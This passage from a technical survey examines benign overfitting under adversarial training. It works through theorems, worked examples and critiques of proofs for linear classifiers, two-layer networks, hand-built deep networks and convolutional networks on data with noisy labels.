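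The 45 correctly labelled examples each add $\mu$ to the sum, and the five mislabelled ones each subtract it. This leaves $40\mu$, which has length 400. The 50 noise vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, so their sum has length about $\sqrt{50\times 10{,}000}\approx 707$. Together these give $\|\theta\|\approx 810$.

For a mislabelled training point, the signal contributes $-40\times 100 = -4{,}000$ to $y\,\theta^\top x$, which pulls the point towards its true class. But the point's own noise vector is one of the 50 in the sum, and its inner product with itself is about $10{,}000$. The total is therefore about $6{,}000$, and dividing by 810 gives a distance of about 7.4 from the boundary, on the side that matches the wrong label.

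A new input gets no such contribution, because its noise is not in the sum. The signal puts it at an average distance of $4{,}000/810\approx 4.9$ from the boundary, on the correct side, and its noise shifts this distance randomly with a standard deviation of 1. An $\ell_2$ attacker with $\tau=2$ reduces the average to 2.9, so the attack works on only about 0.2% of new inputs. The robust test error against noisy labels is therefore about 10.2%, and the best possible is 10%.

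The classifier fits the five wrong labels using directions almost entirely specific to those five examples. Sanyal and colleagues' argument, in which an attacker moves a new input onto a mislabelled one, does not apply here because two inputs typically lie about 141 apart, roughly 70 times the attacker's budget.

### The two error bounds

Chen and colleagues proved a general version for gradient descent on the robust training loss. Their theorem assumes that

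- the dimension $d$ is at least a large constant times both $n\|\mu\|^2$ and $n^2\log(n/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure;
- the label noise rate $\beta$ is below a small constant;
- $\|\mu\|^2$ is at least a large constant times both $\log(n/\delta)$ and $\tau\|\mu\|_q$;
- the budget $\tau$ is below a constant and also below the *margin*, the largest budget at which some linear classifier can still fit every attacked training example.

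After $t$ steps of training, let

$$A_t = \frac{\|\mu\|^2-4\tau\|\mu\|_q}{(C_2+\tau)\sqrt d} \;-\; C_3\,\frac{\|\mu\|\log n}{\log t}.$$

Then, for sufficiently large $t$,

$$\text{clean test error} \le \beta + e^{-C_1A_t^2}, \qquad \text{robust test error} \le \beta + e^{-C_1(A_t-\tau s)^2},$$

where $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants, $s=1$ for $p\le 2$ and $s=d^{1/q-1/2}$ for $p>2$. Up to constants, $A_t$ is a lower bound on the distance of a typical new input from the boundary, and $\tau s$ is the most that an attack can take away from it. The bounds are useful only if the difference is positive. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack $s=\sqrt d$, since changing each of $d$ coordinates by $\tau$ moves the input a Euclidean distance of $\tau\sqrt d$.

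As training continues, the second term of $A_t$ vanishes. For an $\ell_2$ attack with a fixed budget, the rest of $A_t$ scales as $\|\mu\|^2/\sqrt d$. If $\|\mu\|$ scales as $d^r$, this becomes $d^{2r-1/2}$, which increases with $d$ only when $r>1/4$. The condition that $d$ exceed a multiple of $n\|\mu\|^2$ limits $r$ to at most $1/2$. When $1/4<r\le 1/2$, both test errors approach $\beta$ as $d$ grows.

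The signal can therefore be weak compared with the noise, but the attack must be even weaker. The budget stays fixed while $\|\mu\|$ grows, so the attacker can cover only a shrinking fraction of the distance between the classes. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the budget must also shrink at least as fast as $\|\mu\|/d$. Wang and colleagues' later theorem for two-layer networks allows a larger $\ell_2$ budget, proportional to $\|\mu\|$, when $d$ is of the same order as $n\|\mu\|^2$.

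### How the proof works

The proof uses the signed examples $z_i=y_ix_i$. In high dimension, with high probability, every $z_i$ has squared length of order $d$, while the inner product of any two is much smaller, at most of order $\|\mu\|^2+\sqrt{d\log(n/\delta)}$. The examples are therefore nearly perpendicular, so some linear classifier fits them all, including the mislabelled ones. The inner product $\mu^\top z_i$ is close to $\|\mu\|^2$ for a correctly labelled example and $-\|\mu\|^2$ for a mislabelled one.

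The next step is to bound how much influence the wrong labels can gain. Gradient descent weights each example by its current loss, so a mislabelled example that is hard to fit might dominate training. But the examples are nearly perpendicular, so each one's contribution to a gradient step mostly lowers its own loss. An example with an unusually high loss contributes more, and its loss soon falls back towards the others. The attack multiplies every loss by the same factor, $\exp(\tau\|\theta\|_q)$, so it doesn't change their ratios. Chen and colleagues conclude that the largest loss never exceeds a constant times the smallest. If few labels are wrong, the mislabelled examples therefore account for at most an eighth of the total loss.

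It follows that every step turns $\theta$ towards $\mu$. With step size $\alpha$ and total robust training loss $L$, a step raises $\mu^\top\theta$ by at least

$$\alpha\Big(\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{4}-\tau\|\mu\|_q\Big)L,$$

while it lengthens $\theta$ by at most a constant times $\alpha\sqrt d\,L$. Dividing the accumulated gains by the accumulated length gives a lower bound on $\mu^\top\theta/\|\theta\|$, the average distance of new inputs from the boundary. A standard concentration inequality then limits how many new inputs fall well short of that average.

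The resulting bound is loose in two ways. It adds up the lengths of the updates, which overstates the length of their sum when they point in different directions. In the example with 50 points, this method would bound $\|\theta\|$ by about 5,000 instead of 810, and the guaranteed distance of a new input would be 0.8 instead of 4.9. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the example, where $\|\mu\|$ is exactly $d^{1/4}$, even though the classifier works well. The term with $\log t$ also seems unnecessary. It appears because Chen and colleagues first take the limit of infinite training and then correct for stopping early, but their bounds on $\mu^\top\theta$ and $\|\theta\|$ already hold at every step and can be divided directly.

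The part of the proof that handles the attack is less secure. The theorem requires only that $\tau$ be below some constant, but the proof of the balanced-loss step in Chen and colleagues' appendix uses a limit below $1/2$, so it doesn't cover the example's $\tau=2$. The same proof also appears to drop a factor of $d$ from a term that should be of order $n\tau d$. With the factor restored, the argument would cover only budgets of order $1/n$. For $\ell_2$ attacks, a sharper estimate fixes this by reducing the term to order $n\tau\sqrt d$, which the assumption on the dimension keeps small. The $\ell_\infty$ case would need a further argument.

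### Experiments on artificial data and on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tested the predicted threshold at $r=1/4$ with 50 training examples, 2,000 test examples, Gaussian noise and a label noise rate of 0.1. They let $\|\mu\|$ grow as $d^{0.2}$, $d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, for dimensions $d$ up to about 2,500. They trained for 1,000 steps with a perturbation budget of 0.1 in $\ell_2$ or 0.01 in $\ell_\infty$, and averaged all results over ten runs. The training error reached zero every time.

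| Signal strength | Clean and robust test error as $d$ grows |
|---|---|
| $\|\mu\| = d^{0.2}$ | fall at first, then rise |
| $\|\mu\| = d^{0.3}$ | fall steadily towards 0.1 |
| $\|\mu\| = d^{0.4}$ | fall steadily towards 0.1 |

The pattern matches the theory on both sides of the threshold. It also appears at dimensions too small for the theorem, which requires $d$ well above 2,500 for 50 examples. In a second set of runs, with $d=200$ and $\|\mu\|=d^{0.3}$, the robust error generally grew as the $\ell_2$ budget $\tau$ increased from 0.01 to 0.2. These budgets are small, since even at $d=200$ two inputs typically lie about 20 apart.

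Photographs do not fall into two round clusters, and overfitting in adversarial training is usually harmful on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues asked whether the shape of the data distribution could be responsible. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the CIFAR-10 images, kept only the images to which it gave high probability, and adversarially trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on them. Overfitting became much less severe with all ten classes, and essentially benign when the network only had to distinguish aeroplanes from cars.

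This experiment is weak evidence for the theorem. The filter selects typical images as well as Gaussian-looking ones, and Sanyal and colleagues observed that atypical images are among the hardest for adversarially trained networks to fit. Removing them might therefore reduce overfitting regardless of how the remaining images are distributed. Chen and colleagues also do not report adding label noise, so the experiment does not test whether a network can fit wrong labels harmlessly.

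### Did the classifier really fit the attacked examples?

Wang and colleagues object that Chen and colleagues never showed the robust training error to be small, "making their claim questionable". A classifier that ignored the wrong labels would also have a low robust test error, but it would not be overfitted. Chen and colleagues' two theorems indeed bound only test errors. They report zero training error in their experiments but don't specify whether an attacker had perturbed the training examples.

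The proof nevertheless implies that $\theta$ eventually fits the wrong labels. By one of its lemmas, the direction of $\theta$ converges to that of $w$, the classifier with the largest *adversarial margin*. This is the classifier whose worst training example, after the worst attack, lies as far as possible on the side its label requires. Since the theorem assumes that $\tau$ is below the margin, $w$ fits every attacked training example, so $\theta$ eventually does too.

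The lemma alone gives a very slow guarantee. Its bound on the difference in direction is proportional to $\log n/\log t$, so halving it means squaring the number of training steps. Chen and colleagues took the lemma from *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019), which also contains a bound on the robust training loss. Li, Fang and colleagues proved that, for budgets below the margin, the average loss falls at least as fast as a constant times $\log^2 t/t$, so halving this bound takes only a little more than twice as many steps. A misclassified example has an exponential loss of at least 1, so once the average falls below $1/n$, every training example is classified correctly, even under attack.

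Wang and colleagues are therefore right that the paper omits the statement, but the statement is true in the paper's setting. In the example with 50 points, the averaging classifier already fits every training example under an attack with $\tau=2$, because even the mislabelled ones lie about 7.4 from the boundary.

### When robust fitting stops being benign

Fitting every attacked training example does not ensure a low robust test error. Li and colleagues proved that, for $\ell_2$ attacks smaller than the margin, adversarial training converges to the maximum-margin classifier, as training on clean data does. In the example, this classifier gives each mislabelled point about 1.7 times the weight of a correctly labelled one. It places all 50 training points at a distance of about 16 from the boundary, but new inputs lie only about 4.25 from it on average.

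The table gives approximate robust test errors for three classifiers in the example. The first uses $\mu$ as $\theta$. It requires knowing $\mu$ in advance and does not fit the wrong labels.

| $\ell_2$ budget $\tau$ | $\theta=\mu$ | Averaging classifier | Maximum-margin classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 10.2% | 11% |
| 4 | 10% | 26% | 46% |
| 6 | 10% | 87% | 96% |

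Overfitting is benign at $\tau=2$ but disastrous at $\tau=6$, even though the maximum-margin classifier still fits every attacked training example and a nearly perfect robust classifier exists. Training further from the averaging classifier towards the maximum-margin one also raises the robust test error, because the extra weight on mislabelled examples turns $\theta$ away from $\mu$.

For independently flipped labels, Wang and colleagues proved that every classifier has a robust test error of at least 50% once the budget $\tau$ reaches $\|\mu\|$, which is 10 in the example. Adversarial training could still fit all the attacked training examples up to the margin, a budget of about 16. Li and colleagues showed that beyond the margin, adversarial training cannot fit them all and becomes equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of $\theta$.

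### Why linear regression gives the opposite answer

Hao and Zhang proved that the minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression can be almost perfect on clean inputs but arbitrarily bad under attack. They say Chen and colleagues' result applies to data with little noise. This only partly explains why the two results differ, since Chen and colleagues' result requires the rate of wrong labels to be below a constant, but not to shrink as the dimension grows.

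The difference doesn't come from adversarial training either. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that with more parameters than examples, adversarial training returns exactly the minimum-norm interpolator as long as the attack budget is below a threshold. The norm depends on the attack, and for $\ell_2$ attacks it is the ordinary length. Above the threshold, adversarial training stops interpolating. For the earlier regression example, with only noise to fit, the paper's formula gives a threshold of roughly 0.009. The attack with $\tau=0.1$ that did so much damage there is about ten times larger, so training against it would not have fit the data perfectly.

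In regression, it may well be right to respond to attacks by fitting the training labels less closely. *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2023) studied a two-stage method that first fits a ridge regression, then uses it to label unlimited new inputs for adversarial training. With 50 labelled examples in 200 dimensions, the best ridge penalty in the first stage was close to zero without an attack, about 1 for an attack budget of 0.3 and about 3 for a budget of 0.5.

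One difference is the size of the attack relative to the data. The attack in the regression example moved an input by 100 standard deviations of the data in that direction, whereas $\tau=2$ in the classification example is only about two standard deviations. The classification example also fails Hao and Zhang's condition that the noise variance be much larger than the tail variance divided by $n$. The tail variance divided by $n$ is about $10{,}000/50=200$, but flipping 10% of the $\pm 1$ labels creates a noise variance of only 0.36. Dividing all the inputs by 100 would satisfy the condition, but the same attack would then have a budget of 0.02 and would move the prediction by less than 0.1 along the fitted noise, when the two labels are 2 apart.

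Classification and regression also count errors differently. In the example, every training point lies equally far from the boundary, so the maximum-margin classifier, once rescaled, is also the minimum-norm regression fit to the labels $+1$ and $-1$. For a new input whose true label is $+1$, this function returns about 0.27 on average, and about 0.14 after an attack with $\tau=2$. Both values have the correct sign, so the classifier is right. But 0.27 is a poor regression estimate even without an attack, because the average observed label of such inputs is 0.8.

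## Two-layer neural networks that fit wrong labels and stay robust

In high dimensions, a linear classifier can fit wrong labels harmlessly by using the noise in each mislabeled example. Chen and colleagues left the extension to neural networks as future work, calling it "highly non-trivial". Wang and colleagues proved that adversarially trained networks with one hidden layer can also overfit benignly on the same kind of data. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) had already shown that such networks, when trained without an attacker, can fit every label and still reach the best achievable test error, even when a constant fraction of the labels are wrong.

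### The network and the data

The network has $m$ hidden units, or neurons, and computes

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^m a_s\,\phi(w_s^\top x).$$

Each weight vector $w_s$ has one entry for every input coordinate, so the network is fully connected. Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that benign overfitting under adversarial training had previously been observed only in CNNs, but this network has no filters that slide across an image. Their introduction correctly calls it a two-layer network.

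Training changes only the vectors $w_s$. Half of the output weights $a_s$ are fixed at $+1$ and the other half at $-1$. The activation $\phi$ can be a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero; a leaky ReLU, which multiplies them by a small slope; or a smoothed leaky ReLU.

At the start, each neuron with $a_s=+1$ is paired with a neuron that has $a_s=-1$ and the same random weights. Their outputs cancel, so the network returns zero for every input and no attack can change its output. The algorithm therefore takes its first step on unperturbed examples and uses adversarially perturbed ones from the second step on.

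The initial weights are also extremely small, with a standard deviation of at most $\eta/\sqrt{md}$, where the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/(Cd^2)$ and $C$ is a large constant. With 1,000 neurons and a million input dimensions, the standard deviation is below $10^{-16}$. The first step therefore changes the weights by much more than their initial size, which takes the network out of the NTK regime.

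The inputs again form two clouds, $x=\tilde y\mu+\xi$, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The noise $\xi$ has independent coordinates and a density that falls off at least as fast as some Gaussian's. The main conditions, using the same constant $C$ throughout, are that

- the dimension $d$ is at least $C$ times both $n\|\mu\|^2$ and $n^2(\log(n/\delta)+\tau^2)$;
- the label noise rate $\beta$ is at most $1/C$;
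- the number of examples $n$ is at least $C\log(m/\delta)$;
- the $\ell_2$ budget $\tau$ is at most $\|\mu\|$.

The first condition makes the training examples nearly perpendicular. Wang and colleagues say a longer proof could remove the $\tau^2$ from it. The signal must also be strong enough. For smooth activations, $\|\mu\|^4$ must be at least $Cd$. For ReLU and leaky ReLU, $\|\mu\|^4$ need only exceed a constant times $d/n$, up to a logarithmic factor, so more data can make up for a weaker signal. In both cases, $\|\mu\|^2$ must also be at least $C\log(n/\delta)$.

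### What the theorem guarantees

Under these conditions, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, a network trained for long enough has zero robust training error and a robust training loss as small as one likes. On new inputs,

$$\text{clean test error}\le\beta+2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{c\lambda n\|\mu\|^4}{C^2d}\Big),$$

$$\text{robust test error}\le\beta+2\exp\!\left(-c\lambda\|\mu\|^2\Big(\frac{\|\mu\|}{C}\sqrt{\frac nd}-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\right).$$

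Here $c$ is another constant, and $\lambda$ measures how tightly the noise concentrates (it is 1 for a standard Gaussian). The robust bound holds only when the difference inside the inner brackets is nonnegative. The other guarantees hold for every budget up to $\|\mu\|$, so a training attack as large as the signal doesn't weaken the bound on clean error.

With $n=100$, $\|\mu\|=40$ and $d=1{,}000{,}000$, $\|\mu\|\sqrt{n/d}$ is $0.4$, so the robust bound applies to attack budgets up to $16/C$. If $C$ were 1, the exponent for an attack with $\tau=8$ would be $-64c\lambda$, and the robust test error would be almost exactly $\beta$ unless $c$ were small. If $C$ were 10, the largest permitted budget would be 1.6, and the exponent would be only $-2.56c\lambda$ even without an attack.

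Wang and colleagues do not give a value for $C$, but their appendix for smooth activations requires it to be at least $32C_2/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the activation and $C_2$ depends on other constants in the proof. Substituting their definitions gives a minimum of at least 19,000 in the most favourable case, and other steps in the proof require a larger $C$. The theorem would then require over 26,000 training examples, with at most one wrong label in 19,000. Since $d$ must be at least $Cn\|\mu\|^2$, the budget in the robust bound cannot exceed $\|\mu\|/C^{3/2}$, which is less than a millionth of $\|\mu\|$. The theorem therefore establishes how the error scales, but gives no guarantee for a problem with 100 examples.

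The true behaviour is probably much better than these constants suggest. Consider the averaging classifier $\theta=\sum_i y_ix_i$ from the linear case, with standard Gaussian noise and 10 of the 100 labels wrong. On average, a new input lies on the correct side of the classifier's boundary at a distance of 12.2, which is $0.3\|\mu\|$, as if $C$ were about 1.3. An attack with $\tau=10$ would succeed on only about 1.4% of new inputs.

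The same calculation shows why the training guarantee holds for larger attack budgets than the test guarantee. The mislabelled training points lie about 83 from the boundary, so the classifier still fits them under an attack with $\tau=40$, even though the same attack would make it misclassify almost every new input.

Robustness also needs more data: for a fixed ratio $\tau/\|\mu\|$, the number of examples must grow in proportion to $d/\|\mu\|^2$, whereas low clean error needs only about $d/\|\mu\|^4$, up to constants and logarithms.

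### Attacks that merge the two classes

An attacker with budget $\|\mu\|$ can defeat any classifier, however it was trained. For any noise vector $\xi$, the attacker can move the input $\mu+\xi$ by $-\mu$ and the input $-\mu+\xi$ by $+\mu$, so that both become $\xi$. Any label the classifier gives $\xi$ is wrong for one of the two inputs. Because the noise has the same distribution in both classes, the attacker can cause an error, measured against the true labels, on at least half of all inputs.

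Wrong labels do not lower this bound. Let $P\ge 1/2$ be the share of inputs for which the attacker can make the classifier miss the true class. When the observed label is wrong, the attacker fails only if the classifier gives that wrong label throughout the ball, which can happen for at most a share $P$ of inputs. If labels flip independently with probability $\beta<1/2$, the robust test error is therefore at least

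$$(1-\beta)P+\beta(1-P)=\beta+(1-2\beta)P\ge\tfrac12.$$

With a smaller budget, the attacker can still merge some pairs of inputs, namely those whose noise vectors differ by $2(\|\mu\|-\tau)$ in the direction of $\mu$. How many errors this forces depends on how much the noise distribution overlaps with a copy of itself shifted by that distance. For standard Gaussian noise, Wang and colleagues' lower bound becomes

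$$\text{robust test error}\ge\beta+\frac{1-2\beta}{2}\,\Phi\big(-(\|\mu\|-\tau)\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$.

Wang and colleagues describe their upper and lower bounds as roughly matching when $n\|\mu\|^2/d$ is at least a constant. The bounds match only in the order of the exponent, so the budgets at which robustness fails can still differ greatly. In the example with $\|\mu\|=40$ and $\beta=0.1$, the lower bound is only about 10.9% at $\tau=38$, while the averaging classifier fails on about half of new inputs at $\tau=12.2$. A classifier that used $\mu$ directly would withstand most budgets in between, but the theorem doesn't show that training can find one.

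### Why the attack barely changes training

Because the initial weights are so small, the first step makes each neuron's weight vector almost a weighted sum of the signed examples $y_ix_i$, multiplied by $a_s$. Suppose for simplicity that every neuron uses the same sum $v$, so that half the neurons have weights $v$ and the other half $-v$. A leaky ReLU with slope $g$ for negative values satisfies $\phi(z)-\phi(-z)=(1+g)z$. The network's output is then

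$$f(x)=\frac{\sqrt m}{2}(1+g)\,v^\top x,$$

which is exactly linear in $x$. Real neurons weight the examples differently, but Wang and colleagues show that training is nearly linear and stays close to ordinary training on unperturbed inputs.

The attack is harder to analyse than in the linear case, where it has a simple formula. When $\tau=\|\mu\|$, an attacker could erase the signal from every training example by moving it directly against $\mu$. But the attack that most increases the loss moves along the network's weights, which consist almost entirely of sums of earlier training examples. Wang and colleagues prove that the perturbed examples therefore stay within a distance of 1 of the *span* of the training inputs, the set of all their weighted sums.

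Such an attack moves examples mostly in noise directions. In the example, the cosine of the angle between the averaging classifier and $\mu$ is about 0.3, so an attack of length 40 moves a training example only about 12 along $\mu$, and about 70% of the signal remains. Correctly labelled examples still pull the weights towards the signal and mislabelled ones against it.

The proof must next show that the mislabelled examples cannot dominate training. Unlike in the linear case, the attack affects each example differently and changes from one training step to the next. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the network before and after each step at the same perturbed input, to separate changes in the network from changes in the attack. As with linear classifiers, training on an example mostly lowers that example's own loss, so no example's influence on the gradient exceeds a constant times another's.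 A small enough fraction of wrong labels therefore cannot outweigh the rest.

The network therefore learns enough of the signal to classify new inputs. Let $\|W\|$ be the largest factor by which the hidden weights can stretch an input. The average output for the correct class, divided by $\|W\|$, is at least a constant times $\|\mu\|^2\sqrt{n/d}$. An attack can reduce this ratio by at most $\tau$, and a concentration inequality then gives the two error bounds.

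This part of the argument also corrects the earlier proof by Frei and colleagues, which averages over new inputs without accounting for how the slopes of the activations depend on the input. Wang and colleagues' correction adds the condition that $d$ is at most $\|\mu\|^4/C$.

In a separate argument, Wang and colleagues show that the robust training loss goes to zero by comparing two rates of growth. Each step lengthens the weights in the direction of the signal, by an amount proportional to the examples' remaining influence. For ReLU networks, however, the total length of the weights after $T$ steps is at most of order $\sqrt T$. The average influence and the loss must therefore both fall at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. Tracking the loss directly from step to step fails because a change in the attack can add a term proportional to the size of the weights, which may grow without limit.

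The bounds on new inputs have the same form for any training budget, including zero, so a network trained on clean inputs would get the same guarantee against an attack at test time. The theorem shows that a network can fit every attacked example and still be robust, but it does not show that adversarial training makes the network more robust than ordinary training would. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result that, for linear classifiers and small $\ell_2$ budgets, both kinds of training converge to the same solution.

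### Experiments on artificial data and handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues tested the predictions on 100 training examples with 10% of the labels flipped, using standard Gaussian noise and 2,000 test examples. They trained a ReLU network with 1,000 neurons for 1,000 steps against a 20-step PGD attack, and it matched the given labels on all the attacked training examples, including the flipped ones.

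In one experiment, $\tau$ was always $0.1\|\mu\|$, while $\|\mu\|$ ranged from 1 to 10 and $d$ from 1,000 to 18,000. As the theorem predicts, clean accuracy dropped when $d$ exceeded roughly a multiple of $\|\mu\|^4$, and robust accuracy dropped when $d$ exceeded roughly a multiple of $\|\mu\|^2$. This is only a rough test of the exponents, because if the threshold grows as $\|\mu\|^4$, an eighteenfold range in $d$ corresponds to about a twofold range in $\|\mu\|$.

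In other runs, with $\|\mu\|=5$, dimensions around 1,000 and budgets of 5% to 15% of $\|\mu\|$, the robust training loss fell towards zero during training while the robust test error approached the label noise rate of 10%. A weaker signal, a higher dimension or a larger relative budget raised the robust test error.

These settings are outside the range the theorem covers. For 100 examples, the theorem requires the dimension $d$ to exceed 50,000 even if $C$ is only 1, and the experiments used PyTorch's default initial weights and a learning rate of 0.1 instead of the tiny values in the proof. The results therefore suggest that benign overfitting occurs well beyond that range. Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy with the same PGD attack they used in training, so a stronger attack might find more errors.

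They also trained networks on 100 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, at sizes from 25 to 784 pixels. Robust training loss and robust test error both went to zero, and the paper reports the same transitions in $d$ and $\|\mu\|$. But all the labels were correct, so the experiment did not test whether a network can fit wrong labels harmlessly.

The meaning of $\|\mu\|$ also changes in this experiment. Wang and colleagues scaled every image to length $\|\mu\|$ and scaled the attack with it, so the classification problem is equally hard at every $\|\mu\|$. But in the artificial data, a larger $\|\mu\|$ strengthens the signal relative to the noise. The transition in $\|\mu\|$ on MNIST may therefore reflect how far training progresses in 1,000 steps.

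### Why image classifiers can still overfit

Image classifiers often show robust overfitting in practice. Wang and colleagues think this does not contradict their theorem, because the theorem applies to one particular data distribution and limits the size of the attack. They cite experiments by Dong and colleagues (2021) and Yu and colleagues (2022) in which adversarial training with small attack budgets did not lead to overfitting. They also cite Xing and colleagues (2022), who found that adversarial training with small budgets follows nearly the same path as ordinary training.

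This explanation is plausible but hard to check on photographs. In the theorem, a budget is small if it is small compared with $\|\mu\|$. Photographs have no known $\mu$, so it is unclear whether the usual CIFAR-10 budget of $8/255$ counts as small. Wang and colleagues leave moderately large attacks, more general distributions, and problems in which $d$ and $n$ are of similar size to future work.

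### Deep networks constructed by hand

*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, infinitely many deep ReLU networks fit every attacked example and are still robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. It does not address how to train them. The two classes must lie at least $2\tau$ apart, which rules out the merging attack at any smaller budget. The training inputs must also be far enough apart that the balls around them do not overlap, and the probability of each label must vary smoothly and stay away from 50%.

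The construction starts with a network that closely approximates the true label probabilities. It replaces that network's output with the observed label in a cube of side $2\tau$ around each training input. The output returns to that of the original network over a border of width at most $h\tau$, for any chosen $h$ between 0 and 1. The resulting network therefore fits every attacked training example, including the mislabelled ones, and is correct almost everywhere else.

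The inputs from which an attacker can reach a mislabelled example's cube themselves form a cube, of side about $4\tau$. If $K$ is the highest density of the inputs relative to a uniform distribution on the unit cube, the robust test error exceeds the best possible by at most

$$3Kn\big((4+2h)\tau\big)^d.$$

Suppose that 100 training points form an even grid in the unit square and $\tau=0.005$. The network must repeat the training labels on squares that cover 1% of the area, and an attacker can reach those squares from 4% of the area. Only the squares around mislabelled points cause errors, so if 10% of the labels are wrong, the affected areas are 0.1% and 0.4%. In $d$ dimensions the second volume is $2^d$ times the first, so fitting noise can harm robust accuracy much more than clean accuracy. Shi and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same order in $n$ and $\tau$ for every network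 of comparable size that minimises the robust training loss.

The number of parameters only needs to grow in proportion to $n$, plus a term that depends on how smooth the label probabilities are and how far they stay from 50%. By contrast, an earlier worst-case result required a number of parameters exponential in the dimension.

The theorem's conditions look easy to meet on CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues cite a minimum distance between classes of about 0.21, well above the usual perturbation budget of about 0.03, and in 3,072 dimensions the cubes around all 50,000 training images have a negligible total volume. But photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so the density factor $K$ could be enormous and make the bound useless.

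Training may not find these networks, just as it may not find the classifier that Paleka and Sanyal constructed. Shi and colleagues' construction uses the true label probabilities, which a training algorithm does not know. Other networks of the same size may also reach zero robust training loss but do much worse on new inputs. For their parallel result on regression, Shi and colleagues explicitly leave open how an optimisation algorithm could find the good solutions.

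## Convolutional networks that memorise training images instead of becoming robust

Shi and colleagues built their networks by hand, but theorists have analysed each step of training for small convolutional networks. If the attack removes almost all the class information from an image, adversarial training can lead the network to memorise the noise in each training image. The network then withstands attacks on its training images and classifies clean new images correctly, but fails on new images under attack. If enough class information survives the attack, adversarial training can instead lead the network to rely on that information.

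### Images with one informative patch

The theory uses artificial images made of patches. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version in which each image has two patches of $d$ numbers. One patch is $y\mu$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $\mu$ is a fixed signal vector. The other is random Gaussian noise $\xi$, perpendicular to $\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ per coordinate. Either patch can come first. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), $\|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt d)$, is roughly the length of the signal patch divided by that of the noise patch. The theorem for a simplified vision transformer uses images of the same kind.

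The network applies every filter $w$ to each patch separately and adds the two responses, $\phi(w^\top x_1)+\phi(w^\top x_2)$. Half the filters count toward the label $+1$ and half toward $-1$, and the output is the first group's average response minus the second's. Cao and colleagues use the activation $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)^q$ with $q>2$.

Gradient descent only adds multiples of the training patches to a filter, so every filter is its random starting value plus a multiple of $\mu$ and a multiple of each training image's noise $\xi_i$. A large multiple of $\mu$ helps classify all images, while a large multiple of $\xi_i$ helps only with training image $i$. When all the labels are correct, the network can fit the training data through either $\mu$ or the noise terms.

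### When ordinary training learns the signal

Without an attacker, the outcome depends on a race between the signal and the noise. Let $s$ be a filter's response to the signal and $z_i$ its response to the noise in image $i$, both before the activation. Early in training, one step changes them by amounts proportional to

$$\|\mu\|^2 s^{q-1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}\,z_i^{q-1}.$$

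The factor $1/n$ arises because all $n$ images contain the signal but only one contains $\xi_i$. Because $q>2$, growth accelerates, and a response that starts larger pulls further ahead. The initial responses to the signal and the noise are proportional to $\|\mu\|$ and $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the time each takes to reach a useful size is proportional to $1/\|\mu\|^q$ for the signal and $n/(\sigma\sqrt d)^q$ for the noise. The signal response reaches that size first if $n\cdot\text{SNR}^q$ is larger than 1.

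Cao and colleagues prove this up to logarithmic factors. If $n\cdot\text{SNR}^q$ is large enough, the network reaches any chosen training loss $\epsilon$ with a test loss of at most $6\epsilon+e^{-n^2}$. If $n\cdot\text{SNR}^q$ is small enough, the training loss still falls to $\epsilon$ but the test loss stays above a constant. With $q=3$ and 1,000 images, the transition between these two cases occurs at an SNR of about 0.1. The theorem also requires the dimension to exceed $n^4$ when $q=3$, or $10^{12}$ in this example, even for a network with very few filters.

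This theorem assumes that all labels are correct. When signal learning dominates, the network memorises hardly any noise, and its responses to the noise patches stay near their initial size. The overfitting is therefore benign only in the weaker sense that the network could have memorised the noise but did not need to.

Flipped labels remove that option, because the signal in a mislabelled image points to the wrong answer and the network can fit the label only through the noise. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, allow each label to flip with a small probability $\beta$. They also use the ordinary ReLU ($q=1$) and drop the requirement that the noise be perpendicular to $\mu$. For constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$, they prove that

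$$\text{clean test error}\le\beta+\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\|\mu\|^4}{C_2\sigma^4 d}\Big)\quad\text{if } n\|\mu\|^4\ge C_1\sigma^4 d,$$

$$\text{clean test error}\ge\beta+0.1\quad\text{if } n\|\mu\|^4\le C_3\sigma^4 d.$$

A ReLU has the same slope for every positive input, so a head start no longer speeds up learning. Signal and noise grow together, with the signal response always about $\text{SNR}^2$ times the sum of the noise responses. Once the network fits the training set, each noise response is of order 1 and the signal response is of order $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$. On a new image, the memorised noise adds a random amount of about $\sqrt{n/d}$. Dividing the signal response by this amount and squaring the result gives $n\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma^4d)$, the quantity in the theorem. Wang and colleagues' bound on clean error for fully connected networks depends on the same quantity.

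The signal can be very weak. Ignoring constants, the threshold for 1,000 images in a million dimensions is $\|\mu\|\approx5.6\sigma$, while a noise patch has length $1{,}000\sigma$. The theorem also requires $d$ to exceed multiples of $n^2$ and $n\|\mu\|^2/\sigma^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof, like those for linear classifiers and fully connected networks, shows that the losses of all training images stay within a constant factor of one another, so a few mislabelled images cannot turn the filters away from the signal.

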